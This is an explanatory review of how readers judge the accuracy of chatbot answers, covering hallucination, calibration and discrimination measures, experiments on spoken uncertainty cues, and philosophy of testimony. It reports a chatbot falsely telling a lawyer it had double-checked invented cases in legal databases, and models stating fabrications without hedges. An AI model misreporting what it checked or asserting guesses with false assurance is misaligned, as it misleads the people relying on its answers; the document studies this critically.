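# How readers judge the reliability of AI-generated text without cues of sincerity or hesitation

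## What readers of AI text must judge, and how that judgement is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing writing. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to look up facts, draft documents and get advice. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read just as well. Research on how readers tell right answers from wrong ones draws its concepts from the philosophy of testimony and the psychology of how listeners judge speakers, and its measures from the statistics of forecasting.

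In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation in May 2025. The model's answer was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. Kalai did take his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but in 2001, and his dissertation is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

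A reader could have noticed very little wrong from the answer alone. It gives the right university and field, a year that is off by one, and a plausible dissertation title. A reader who put the same question to other chatbots would have become suspicious, since DeepSeek's placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, each with a different title. A library catalogue would have settled the question. But readers have little reason to check outside the answer until something has raised a doubt.

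Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. Models have improved a good deal since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, scores models from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark was 4.8, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. But the most accurate model on the list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got only 67% of the questions right. The rest were a mixture of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, and readers can recognize only the refusals from the text alone.

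### Competence, sincerity and the cues of speech

Philosophers use the word testimony for telling someone that something is so, in speech or in writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts by observing that people learn much of what they know about history, science and one another this way. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. The hearer assumes that the student is competent, meaning likely to be right about where home is, and sincere, meaning saying what they believe. Testimony can fail on either count, through an honest mistake or a lie.

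People judge competence and sincerity from cues, which are perceptible features of a message or a speaker. Hesitation cues in speech include starting late, pausing halfway, saying "um" and letting the pitch rise at the end. An unsure speaker may also glance away or shrug, and a listener can interrupt with "are you sure?" and watch the reaction. Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mental processes people use to look for reasons to doubt a communicator or a message. Experiments are needed to determine how much vocal and facial cues contribute to it. Text carries none of these vocal or visual cues. At most, it can include hedges, which are words that express uncertainty, such as "I am not sure".

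A reader can still ask a chatbot "are you sure?", but the same process produces both the original answer and the reply. Magnus describes two lawyers who filed court papers in 2023 citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and the chatbot replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. A judge fined both lawyers. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), hallucinations were still appearing in filings by prominent law firms in April 2026.

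The missing voice explains only part of this, since letters and encyclopedia articles have no voice either, and people have long learned from both. Human writing has an author, who believes the sentence or doesn't, and who usually suffers some consequence if it turns out false. Kalai and colleagues remark that a person who fabricates birthdays will soon be embarrassed. Even in an anonymous Wikipedia article, some person decided to assert each sentence. Nobody asserted the sentence about Kalai's dissertation. OpenAI has a reputation, but nobody there read that sentence before it appeared, and nobody's standing there depends on whether Kalai finished in 2001 or 2002. Magnus concludes that chatbots lack the beliefs that knowledge and sincerity require, though philosophers have not agreed on whether chatbot output counts as testimony.

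Without a human author, readers also lose style as evidence of competence. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually spent time around physics. Magnus argues that chatbots, because they are trained on expert prose, write in the style of an expert whether or not the content is right.

### How a language model produces a sentence

To answer a question, the program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It selects one, usually from the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it selects a token that marks the end. The program produced the dissertation answer, including the year 2002, in this way.

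The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, stresses that statements in this text are not labelled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate its overall patterns.

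AI text can be polished but inaccurate, mostly because spelling and punctuation follow consistent patterns, which a large model rarely gets wrong, while facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow none. OpenAI compares predicting such birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to do from the pictures. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. (The bound would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know" to everything, but that would be a poor model of language.) Models get Einstein's birthday right because it appears many times, but they state a wrong birthday for an obscure person with the same grammar and assurance.

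Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, partly on people's ratings of its answers. To some extent they use this stage to teach it to hold back when it is unsure, but the incentives mostly favour guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can never lower the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and systems trained on their ratings learn to favour such answers too.

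OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer 52% of the questions. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model ahead. The comparison shows that a developer can get a model to decline, but the two models differ in too many ways for it to prove that scoring causes hallucination. Kalai and colleagues base that claim on an argument about incentives, not on an experiment.

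AI text also expresses some doubt through hedges, though less than a reader would want. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that involved theoretical impossibilities or plausible things that do not exist. Hedges appeared in 4% of the hallucinated responses from the two oldest models, and in only 29% even from the three models that hallucinated least. Across all 17 models the trend was only suggestive (a rank correlation of −0.46, p = 0.06). The largest models' fabrications included version numbers and quotations from manuals, details that would suggest a human author had looked the thing up.

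The model's internal probabilities do carry some information about which answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use them to compute model confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. For a short written answer, they feed the answer back to the model, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true". Chatbots do not normally display these numbers. In an illustration from the paper, where the correct option is A, the model's confidence in option C is 0.46, but a reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

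A chatbot generates the words "I am 90% sure" like any other text, so they may not match the model's internal probability. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when the model would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again, from linguistic uncertainty, the doubt its words express. They want developers to make the two match, which they consider a form of honesty. This match is perhaps the closest a chatbot could come to sincerity. Like sincerity, it would not establish competence, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

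### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of accepting what a source says without fully checking it. Reliance is acting on what the source says, whether or not one trusts it. A student relies on a chatbot without trusting it if, an hour before a deadline, she pastes in a date she half suspects is wrong. Someone else may trust a chatbot's answer about the moons of Jupiter without ever acting on it. An experimenter who counts how often people follow AI advice is therefore measuring reliance, and can't infer trust directly from that count.

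Trusting a machine also involves less than trusting a person. When a shop's website lists a product as out of stock, Magnus believes it and plans accordingly, but he has no view about the website's sincerity and would not be shocked to find it wrong. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust in objects as an unquestioning attitude, a disposition not to deliberate. Magnus thinks readers should not extend this attitude to chatbots, and that any belief in their output should be based on reflection.

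Selective trust means believing some sources or claims and not others, based on cues or past accuracy, with or without conscious thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hearing that one's team won last night, either from a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter or from a stranger in the street. Someone who believes the friend and doubts the stranger is trusting selectively. Reflective trust is trust that a person has examined and can support with reasons. A reader may have one without the other. For example, a reader who favours longer answers without noticing it trusts selectively but not reflectively. Trust can also be reflective without being selective, as when a reader learns that a chatbot gets 60% of a certain kind of question right and, after thinking it over, believes every answer to exactly that degree. Her reasons are good, but they don't help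 her tell which answers are right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Experimenters ask people for the probability that a given AI answer is correct. This probability is their reader confidence, and it is scored on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. For example, if a well-calibrated reader gives each of a large set of answers a 70% probability, about seven in ten are correct. Discrimination is giving higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

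The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

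For discrimination the measure is the area under the curve (AUC), a name that comes from a graph one can ignore here. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Score a pair 1 if the correct answer received the higher confidence, ½ if the two received the same, and 0 otherwise. AUC is the average score:

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where N₊ and N₋ count the correct and incorrect answers, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the confidences in a pair, and s is the pair's score. A value of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means chance. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives nothing for ties, which would put a reader who always names the same number at 0. The half point is the standard convention and gives 0.5.)

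Now suppose that a chatbot gives ten answers, six correct and four wrong, and that three readers rate them.

| Reader | Confidence in each of the six correct answers | Confidence in each of the four wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 70% | 45% | 0.36 | 1 |
| Clara | 99% | 95% | 0.37 | 1 |

Anna's ten answers all fall in one bin, where her average confidence is 0.6 and the share correct is 0.6, so her ECE is 0. All 24 of her pairs are ties, so her AUC is 0.5. She is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use the same constant 60% to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes leaves readers in roughly the same position, because it applies equally to every answer.

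All six answers in Ben's 70% bin are correct, a gap of 0.3, and all four in his 45% bin are wrong, a gap of 0.45. His ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.36. In all 24 pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, he gave the correct answer higher confidence, so his AUC is 1. His average confidence over all ten answers is also 60%, so an experimenter who used a single wide bin would report an ECE of 0 for him too. ECE depends on the binning, and it does not distinguish underconfidence, which Ben shows in the 70% bin, from overconfidence, which he shows in the 45% bin.

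If each reader looks up any answer rated below 50%, Ben checks only the four wrong ones, while Anna checks nothing and accepts four errors. Raising her threshold to 65% would only make her check all ten, so a good ECE is not enough. A good AUC is not enough either, since Clara ranks the answers perfectly but still accepts all four errors because her 95% rating for them is far above any threshold she would consider. If the stakes are high and Ben acts only when he is at least 80% sure, he also makes mistakes, because he rejects six correct answers.

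Real scores lie between these extremes, and with a middling AUC, avoiding most errors means losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a quarter of its answers wrong and an AUC of 0.71. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding the less confident answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUC was 0.95 or higher. The simulation concerns model confidence, but a reader who discards answers based on her own confidence faces the same trade-off. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

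ECE also depends on which questions the experimenter picks. If Anna keeps saying 60% on a harder set where three in ten answers are correct, her ECE rises from 0 to 0.3 and her AUC stays at 0.5, although she reads the answers the same way. Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions evenly over high and low model confidence, which is sensible for testing discrimination. But a participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy could look overconfident on such a set for that reason alone.

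## Experiments on voice, face and hesitation in human speech

Psychologists have studied spoken doubt mostly with quizzes. Volunteers answer general-knowledge questions aloud and rate how sure they are, and other people then listen to the recordings and guess how sure the speakers were. The results give a fair idea of what listeners can learn about a speaker's competence from the way they answer. Sincerity is less well understood, partly because good liars try to sound truthful.

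### Hesitation in speakers who are unsure

In a 1993 quiz experiment, Smith and Clark asked each participant 40 factual questions in conversation. Participants then went back through the questions and rated how sure they were that they would recognize the right answer if they saw it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. When their feeling of knowing was low, people answered more slowly, and their answers more often ended on a rising pitch or included an "uh" or "um". But they said "I don't know" faster when they had no idea than when they felt they would recognize the answer. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues described this experiment in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (2003) and repeated it with a camera running.

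Swerts and colleagues filmed 20 staff and students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands answering 40 questions from an intelligence test and the game Trivial Pursuit, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. They promised the best player a small prize. Working independently of the ratings, four annotators marked cues in the 800 responses, such as pauses, "uh" and eyebrow movements. Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, appear to report on the same recordings, since the counts of right, wrong and missing answers are identical. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, with speakers at 0 feeling certain that they would not recognize the right answer and those at 1 that they would.

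| Cue | Average feeling of knowing when the answer had the cue | Average when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before answering | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Filler ("uh", "um") | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| High pitch at the end | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Smile | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| "Funny face" | 0.68 | 0.91 |

A "funny face" was any marked expression, typically pressed or stretched lips with widened eyes. All the differences were statistically significant except the one for smiling. People may smile because they are pleased to know the answer or embarrassed that they don't.

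The ratings were a decent guide to accuracy, averaging 0.94 after right answers, 0.70 after wrong ones and 0.43 when the speaker gave no answer. But speakers were, on average, still fairly sure of their wrong answers, so a listener who could read their feeling of knowing perfectly would accept some of those answers.

The cues are also weaker evidence than the table might suggest. Speakers who paused before answering still averaged 0.75. The funny face went with the lowest ratings, but half of the speakers never pulled one while answering. Delays were more common, and the averages in the 2003 paper imply that about one answer in six came after a delay. Counting all the cues in an answer helps somewhat. The count correlated with the speaker's rating at −0.41, so it accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the ratings.

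Krahmer and Swerts found the same reversal for "I don't know" as Smith and Clark had. Speakers who said "uh" before giving up averaged 0.71, against 0.37 for those who didn't, although only nine speakers had enough data to compare. A friend who says "um... no, I don't know" may well remember the answer with a hint, while one who says "no idea" straight away probably won't, but a written "I don't know" looks the same in both cases.

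### What listeners notice

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The feeling of another's knowing*, tested whether listeners pick up on these cues by playing them recorded responses and asking how much the speaker seemed to know. Listeners gave lower estimates when an answer came after a longer delay or with rising pitch, but higher estimates when "I don't know" came after a longer delay. They apparently adjusted for this reversal without being told to.

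Swerts and colleagues then added video. They chose 60 clips from their recordings, half of them answers and half "I don't know" responses, and had 120 students rate them from 1 to 7. A third of the students watched the clips with sound, a third watched them silent, and a third heard only the sound. With the picture alone, responses from speakers with a high feeling of knowing scored 1.5 points above those from speakers with a low one. The gap was 2.2 points with the sound alone and 2.7 with both. *Audiovisual prosody and feeling of knowing* (2005), a later journal article by Krahmer and Swerts, also found that sound and picture together led to more accurate judgements.

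A gap of 2.7 is large on a seven-point scale, but the experiment made the task easier than it would be in ordinary life. The clips came from the top and bottom of each speaker's own ratings, so the judges rarely encountered a moderately sure speaker. Viewers of the silent film could also see how long speakers waited before talking, as well as their faces. The researchers noticed this and planned to repeat the test with the opening pauses cut out.

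A more serious limitation here is that nobody in the experiment read a transcript. We have to use the speakers' behavior to estimate what a reader would miss, and some of that behavior would show in writing. For one question, speakers had to name the illustrator of a famous Dutch children's book. One speaker replied "Fiep Westendorp", which is correct. Another said "uh", started on the same name and paused in the middle of it. A third asked whether it wasn't Annie M.G. Schmidt, which is wrong. A reader would see the doubt in the third reply because it is phrased as a question, but the first two would look identical in normal writing. Unsure speakers also used more words, which a verbatim transcript would preserve, but people seldom write down their own false starts.

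The judges also rated how sure the speaker seemed, not whether the answer was right. Hesitation is only loosely related to confidence, and confidence is only loosely related to accuracy. The Tilburg results don't show how often a listener would catch wrong answers by ear, though the rate must be lower than the 2.7-point gap might suggest.

Hesitation has causes other than doubt about the facts. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) reviews evidence that people also hesitate before a change of topic, or before mentioning something that is hard to describe because it is new, atypical or has no common name. Listeners know this and adjust what they expect to hear next. Someone who says "it's a, um, sort of bracket" may be certain what the object is for.

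*Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched videos of people giving directions. The researchers varied the speakers' gestures and their disfluencies, which are interruptions such as pauses and fillers. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* reports that confident gestures did not hide the doubt that disfluencies signaled. This fits the Tilburg finding that judges got more information from the sound than from the picture.

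### What an unsure voice sounds like

In the quiz experiments, a speaker who pauses also tends to speak more quietly and with rising pitch, so it is hard to tell which feature the listener responded to. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, avoided this problem by using a computer instead of unsure speakers to vary the voice. They recorded meaningless words and had the computer change the pitch, loudness and speed at random. Twenty French listeners heard 880 pairs of these sounds. Each pair had the same word and speaker, and the listener chose the version that sounded more certain. The researchers then used a technique called reverse correlation, which compares the average of the chosen sounds with the average of the rejected ones to find which features made a voice sound certain.

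A rising pitch towards the end, a soft start and slow speech made a voice sound unsure, as did variable pitch and uneven speed. Whether the voice was generally high or low made no reliable difference. The researchers then applied the "certain" and "unsure" patterns to the original recordings and played them to other listeners, 20 French, 22 English and 21 Spanish. All three groups rated the voices in the same way, although the English and Spanish listeners had no exposure to French.

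Goupil and colleagues think these features are side effects of mental effort, which disturbs the breathing and muscle control of normal speech. On this view, unsure speakers sound unsure whether or not they mean to. Smith and Clark focused instead on speakers' reasons for showing doubt. They argued that sounding certain would be misleading, and that a wrong answer is less embarrassing if the speaker sounded doubtful.

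The difference affects how far a listener can rely on the cue, because a speaker can withhold a deliberate signal but may be unable to suppress a side effect. The agreement across languages is some evidence for the side-effect view, and so is an earlier finding, which Goupil and colleagues cite, that intonation changes with certainty even when the speaker has no audience. But French, English and Spanish are related, and the researchers say that speakers of tonal languages, and of languages in which statements often rise in pitch, still need testing. The two views are also compatible, since people may exaggerate or play down a hesitation that began involuntarily.

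Listeners respond to the pattern even when they have no reason to listen for it. In a memory test, 40 French participants heard six invented words and then had to pick out which of three written words had been among them. They had not yet been told that the study involved tone of voice. They remembered words spoken in an unreliable-sounding voice slightly better and recognized them slightly faster, which suggests that a doubtful tone draws attention to words that may need checking. When an AI answer contains one invented date, no similar cue draws the reader's attention to it.

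Listeners also cannot explain how they judge voices. Goupil and colleagues asked participants whether a person who is certain speaks loudly or quietly, fast or slowly, and so on. Participants mostly disagreed with one another, and their opinions had little to do with how they had rated the voices. They did agree that speakers who are certain have lower voices, but this feature had made no reliable difference to the first group's choices. Listeners therefore trust some tones of voice more than others, but with very little reflection. They may not notice that they lose these cues when they switch from listening to reading.

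### Whether a voice gives away a lie

The 20 French listeners in the first experiment also judged which voice in each pair sounded more dishonest, in a separate session a week earlier or later. Nearly the same features made a voice sound dishonest and unsure. In 61% of pairs, listeners picked the same sound as both certain and honest, where chance would give 50%. Agreement between the two questions could hardly have been much higher, because when the researchers secretly repeated some pairs within a session, listeners gave the same answer only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty.

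Inventing a story may well take a liar mental effort, which would explain the overlap. But an honest person struggling to remember will make the same sounds.

In the next experiment, two groups of 20 people heard identical recordings. One group believed that the speakers had been doing a task of varying difficulty and rated how certain they sounded. The other believed that the speakers were playing poker and rated whether they were bluffing. In the first group, 17 people rated the hesitant voices as less certain, as expected, three showed no clear preference, and nobody rated them as more certain. In the poker group, eight people thought that the hesitant voices were bluffing, seven thought that the confident ones were, and five showed no clear preference.

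The seven had a reasonable view, because a sensible bluffer tries to sound confident. The poker group responded to the voices, and its ratings differed between the two types of voice about as much as the first group's did (the difference in size was not statistically significant). But its members disagreed about what a confident voice meant. When listeners suspect that a speaker may be putting on an act, tone of voice no longer shifts their judgments in a consistent direction.

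Goupil and colleagues report that, in earlier research on real lies, speakers' pitch tended to rise and their speech tended to slow down, though the slowing was less dependable. Tone of voice is probably a better guide than whether the speaker looks away. But studies of whether lying has stable effects on behaviour have had mixed results, and the researchers consider it an open question whether people can use such behaviour to spot liars at all.

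The experiments give reasonable support to the idea that readers lose useful evidence of uncertainty, at least when people are answering quiz questions. Readers may lose hardly any usable evidence of lying, but the support for this is weaker. The poker players were imaginary and the "lies" were meaningless words with an altered tone, so listeners' judgments could not be right or wrong. The experiment therefore measured impressions of honesty, not how accurately people catch liars. The volunteers also had nothing at stake, unlike a customer listening to a salesman. In real life, people judge honesty partly from what the speaker stands to gain and whether the story fits with other things they know, and much of this evidence is available to readers too.

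For AI text, the first half is the one that matters more. If Magnus is right that chatbots have no beliefs, a wrong date in an answer isn't a lie, and a perfect lie detector would find nothing. The reader needs to know whether the date is likely to be correct, and a hesitant human voice does carry some information about that. (Swerts and colleagues hoped in 2003 that designers would build such cues into animated talking heads, so the idea of artificial hesitation is much older than ChatGPT.)

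### Doubt in writing

Writers can put their doubts into words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people do this. In the studies it cites, people used and understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also take the same word to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common.

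People also hedge for social reasons. They hedge more when talking to a manager, a teacher or a parent, and someone may say "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" without having any doubt about it. People may overstate their confidence to win an argument. Speakers who give a percentage instead usually round it, and "50%" may mean 47% or that they have no idea.

Writers also choose whether to hedge. If Goupil and colleagues are right about mental effort, speakers don't choose some of the cues that listeners hear, and writing removes those cues most completely. A careless or overconfident speaker may still stumble over an unfamiliar name. In print the stumble is lost, and the reader depends on the writer's willingness to admit doubt.

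### Children, confidence and past mistakes

Krahmer and Swerts repeated their quiz with 21 Dutch children aged seven and eight, using easier questions, and had 40 adults and 40 other children of that age judge the recordings. The children had a fairly good sense of what they knew, with their feeling of knowing averaging 0.96 after right answers and 0.54 after wrong ones. But they showed their certainty or doubt less clearly than adults did, and "uh" in particular was hardly a sign of doubt in a child.

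The children were also poorer judges. With adult speakers, adult judges rated the confident answers 0.79 and the unsure ones 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. The child judges gave 0.66 and 0.47. Part of this difference might come from the rating scales, since the children marked a row of sad and smiling faces while the adults used numbers. Even so, the difference suggests that children are still learning to recognise doubt in a voice or face well into primary school.

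Other abilities develop earlier. According to the studies that Krahmer and Swerts review, children can generally tell accurate from inaccurate informants at the age of three or four, which is a simple form of selective trust. By four, they also understand the difference between a speaker who expresses certainty and one who expresses doubt, at least when the speaker makes it explicit. Past accuracy and explicit hedges are both available to a reader, so the cues that writing preserves are among the first that people learn to use.

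Adults consider both confidence and accuracy when they judge a speaker. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments, including those by Tenney and colleagues (2007 and 2008), in which confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost more credibility than speakers who hedged once people learned of their mistakes. People evidently expect confidence to match accuracy, which is close to what calibration formally measures.

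This correction works only if the mistake comes to light. Someone who hears a colleague confidently state a wrong figure may learn of the error at the next meeting and will then trust that colleague less. A reader who accepts a chatbot's date for an obscure dissertation without checking the library catalogue won't learn of any mistake, and will trust the next answer just as much.

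## Philosophical arguments about when to believe what one is told

Listeners in the voice experiments believed some speakers more readily than others but could seldom explain why. Psychologists can measure how often such judgements are right, while philosophers ask what gives a person good reason to believe what someone tells her, and whether she first needs evidence about the speaker. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposite answers, and most later views descend from one or the other.

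### Hume and Reid

Hume discussed testimony in a chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes his remark that no species of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". Hume thought this reasoning was based on experience. People have found that reports usually match the facts, so they expect the next report to match too, much as they expect bread to nourish them because it always has. They should believe a report as strongly as that record supports. A report of a miracle is much harder to justify believing, since all of ordinary experience counts against it and only the witness's reliability counts in its favour.

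Reid took the other side in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people have natural dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, along with some sense of when not to trust a speaker. He pointed to children. If belief in testimony came from experience, small children would be the hardest people to convince, but they are the easiest, and experience teaches them to hold back. (Children of three or four can already tell accurate informants from inaccurate ones, which fits with Reid's third disposition.)

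This explains why people believe each other, but it doesn't show that they should. Reid defended the habit by comparing testimony with perception. Nobody proves that their eyes are reliable before using them, and any proof would itself depend on using them. We may still believe our eyes until something makes us doubt them, and Reid saw no reason to hold other people's words to a stricter standard.

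### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Reductionists, the modern followers of Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and that these reasons come from perception, memory and inference. On this view, testimony adds no new kind of justification. Anti-reductionists follow Reid and hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a defeater, meaning a reason to think the statement false or the speaker unreliable.

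The most ambitious reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has such evidence. A person has checked only a tiny part of what she has learned about history, medicine or geography, and most of her checks relied on more testimony, as when someone looks in a second atlas to confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia. General evidence also would not help her choose between speakers. If she knows only that most statements are true, she has the same reason to believe each one, like a reader who gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct.

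Coady also argued for Reid's side by imagining visitors to a community whose reports are never true. The visitors could not learn the language, because they would never hear the word for "tree" used for a tree, and they would have no grounds for calling the sounds they heard reports. Coady concluded that any language we can understand must contain many true statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls this argument Davidsonian, after Donald Davidson, who argued similarly about interpreting other people's beliefs.

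Elizabeth Fricker replies in *Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) that the argument proves too little. She accepts that a language would wither if people lied beyond a certain point, but thinks it could survive a great deal of lying, and that one person could lie constantly without endangering it. Her reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

Coady's argument guarantees that a language contains true reports, but a hearer wants to know whether this is one of them.

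Tyler Burge defended the default differently in his 1993 article "Content Preservation". He argued that a message that makes sense is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth. A person may therefore accept what she understands unless she has stronger reasons not to, even if she knows nothing about the speaker.

Critics test this view with strange cases. In one by Jennifer Lackey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, you see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and describes hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. You understand it and have no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be odd to just believe it, because aliens might use notebooks for jokes. You do know roughly what people use diaries for, which suggests that some of the trust that looks like a default comes from experience of other people.

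Reductionists also have a case that is hard to explain. Suppose you arrive in a foreign city and a stranger tells you that your hotel is three blocks down the road. Most people would say you may believe this, though you know almost nothing about the stranger. Some reductionists answer that the setting provides evidence, since few people have any reason to lie about a hotel.

### Fricker's monitoring requirement

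Anti-reductionists argue that people gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust speakers without confirmation. Fricker agrees that people gain knowledge from testimony but rejects the claim that they generally cannot confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. She thinks anti-reductionists win only if reductionists have to defend testimony as a whole, when a hearer needs evidence only about the particular speaker and statement. To get that evidence, hearers may use what they already know about the world, including things other people taught them as children.

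For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy if her statement is sincere and she is competent on the point, meaning that if she were to assert it sincerely, it would be true. The conditional matters because Fricker wants evidence about the speaker herself, not just evidence that the statement is true. If you can see rain through the window and a visitor tells you that it is raining, you know that her statement is true, but you have learned nothing about her, and your belief doesn't rest on her word. Because the definition concerns a single statement, it also allows you to trust a habitual liar about what he had for breakfast.

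Fricker thinks it is gullible to believe speakers without assessing their trustworthiness, and she calls the presumptive right to do so "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She expects hearers to monitor a speaker so that they would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness, but not to investigate everyone. Hearers who notice no such signs may take the speaker to be sincere. They may also assume competence on everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name, workplace or recent meals. On subjects where people are often wrong, they need to know something about this speaker's abilities and circumstances.

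These defaults differ from the presumptive right, though the two can look alike, because Fricker requires the hearer to pay attention. Noticing no signs that a speaker is unreliable is a reason to believe the speaker only if the hearer was watching for such signs.

On Fricker's account, hearers therefore trust selectively all the time. Their trust is reflective only in a weak sense, because much of their monitoring is unconscious. A hearer may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". Fricker accepts this as long as the hearer can add that they can tell that kind of thing, even if they don't know how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fricker's 1995 work also supports a version of the view that exempts young children, who must learn from their parents before they can assess anyone.

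### Whether monitoring works

If hearers are wrong about being able to tell, their defence fails. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues that they usually are wrong, at least about sincerity. For monitoring to protect a hearer from lies, four things have to be true:

1. Liars often give perceptible signs.
2. Hearers watch for those signs and not for others.
3. Hearers notice the signs when they occur.
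4. Hearers' verdicts follow from what they notice.

Michaelian accepts that some signs of lying exist, such as a slightly higher voice and fewer details, but they are small, vary between speakers, and are absent from many lies. Hearers mostly look for the wrong things, such as fidgeting and averted eyes. In experiments where half the statements are lies, they judge about 57% correctly. A hearer who believes an honest speaker would therefore often have believed a liar too, and Michaelian thinks such a belief is not knowledge.

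He then points out that the share of accepted statements that are honest is a better measure than the 57%, because hearers form no belief in statements they think are lies. According to averages he takes from Levine and colleagues (1999), people accept 77.9% of honest statements and 65.1% of lies. The table applies these rates to 1,000 statements. The first two rows follow Michaelian's calculation, and the last two extend it to a setting where lies are rarer, assuming the rates stay the same.

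| Lies among 1,000 statements | Hearer | Honest statements accepted | Lies accepted | Honest share of what she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Believes everything | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | Monitors | 390 | 326 | 54.5% |
| 100 | Believes everything | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | Monitors | 701 | 65 | 91.5% |

When one statement in ten is a lie, the hearer who monitors for lies avoids believing 35 of them but in doing so rejects 199 honest statements. Her beliefs are hardly more reliable than those of someone who believes everything. Both hearers do well almost entirely because the people around them are honest.

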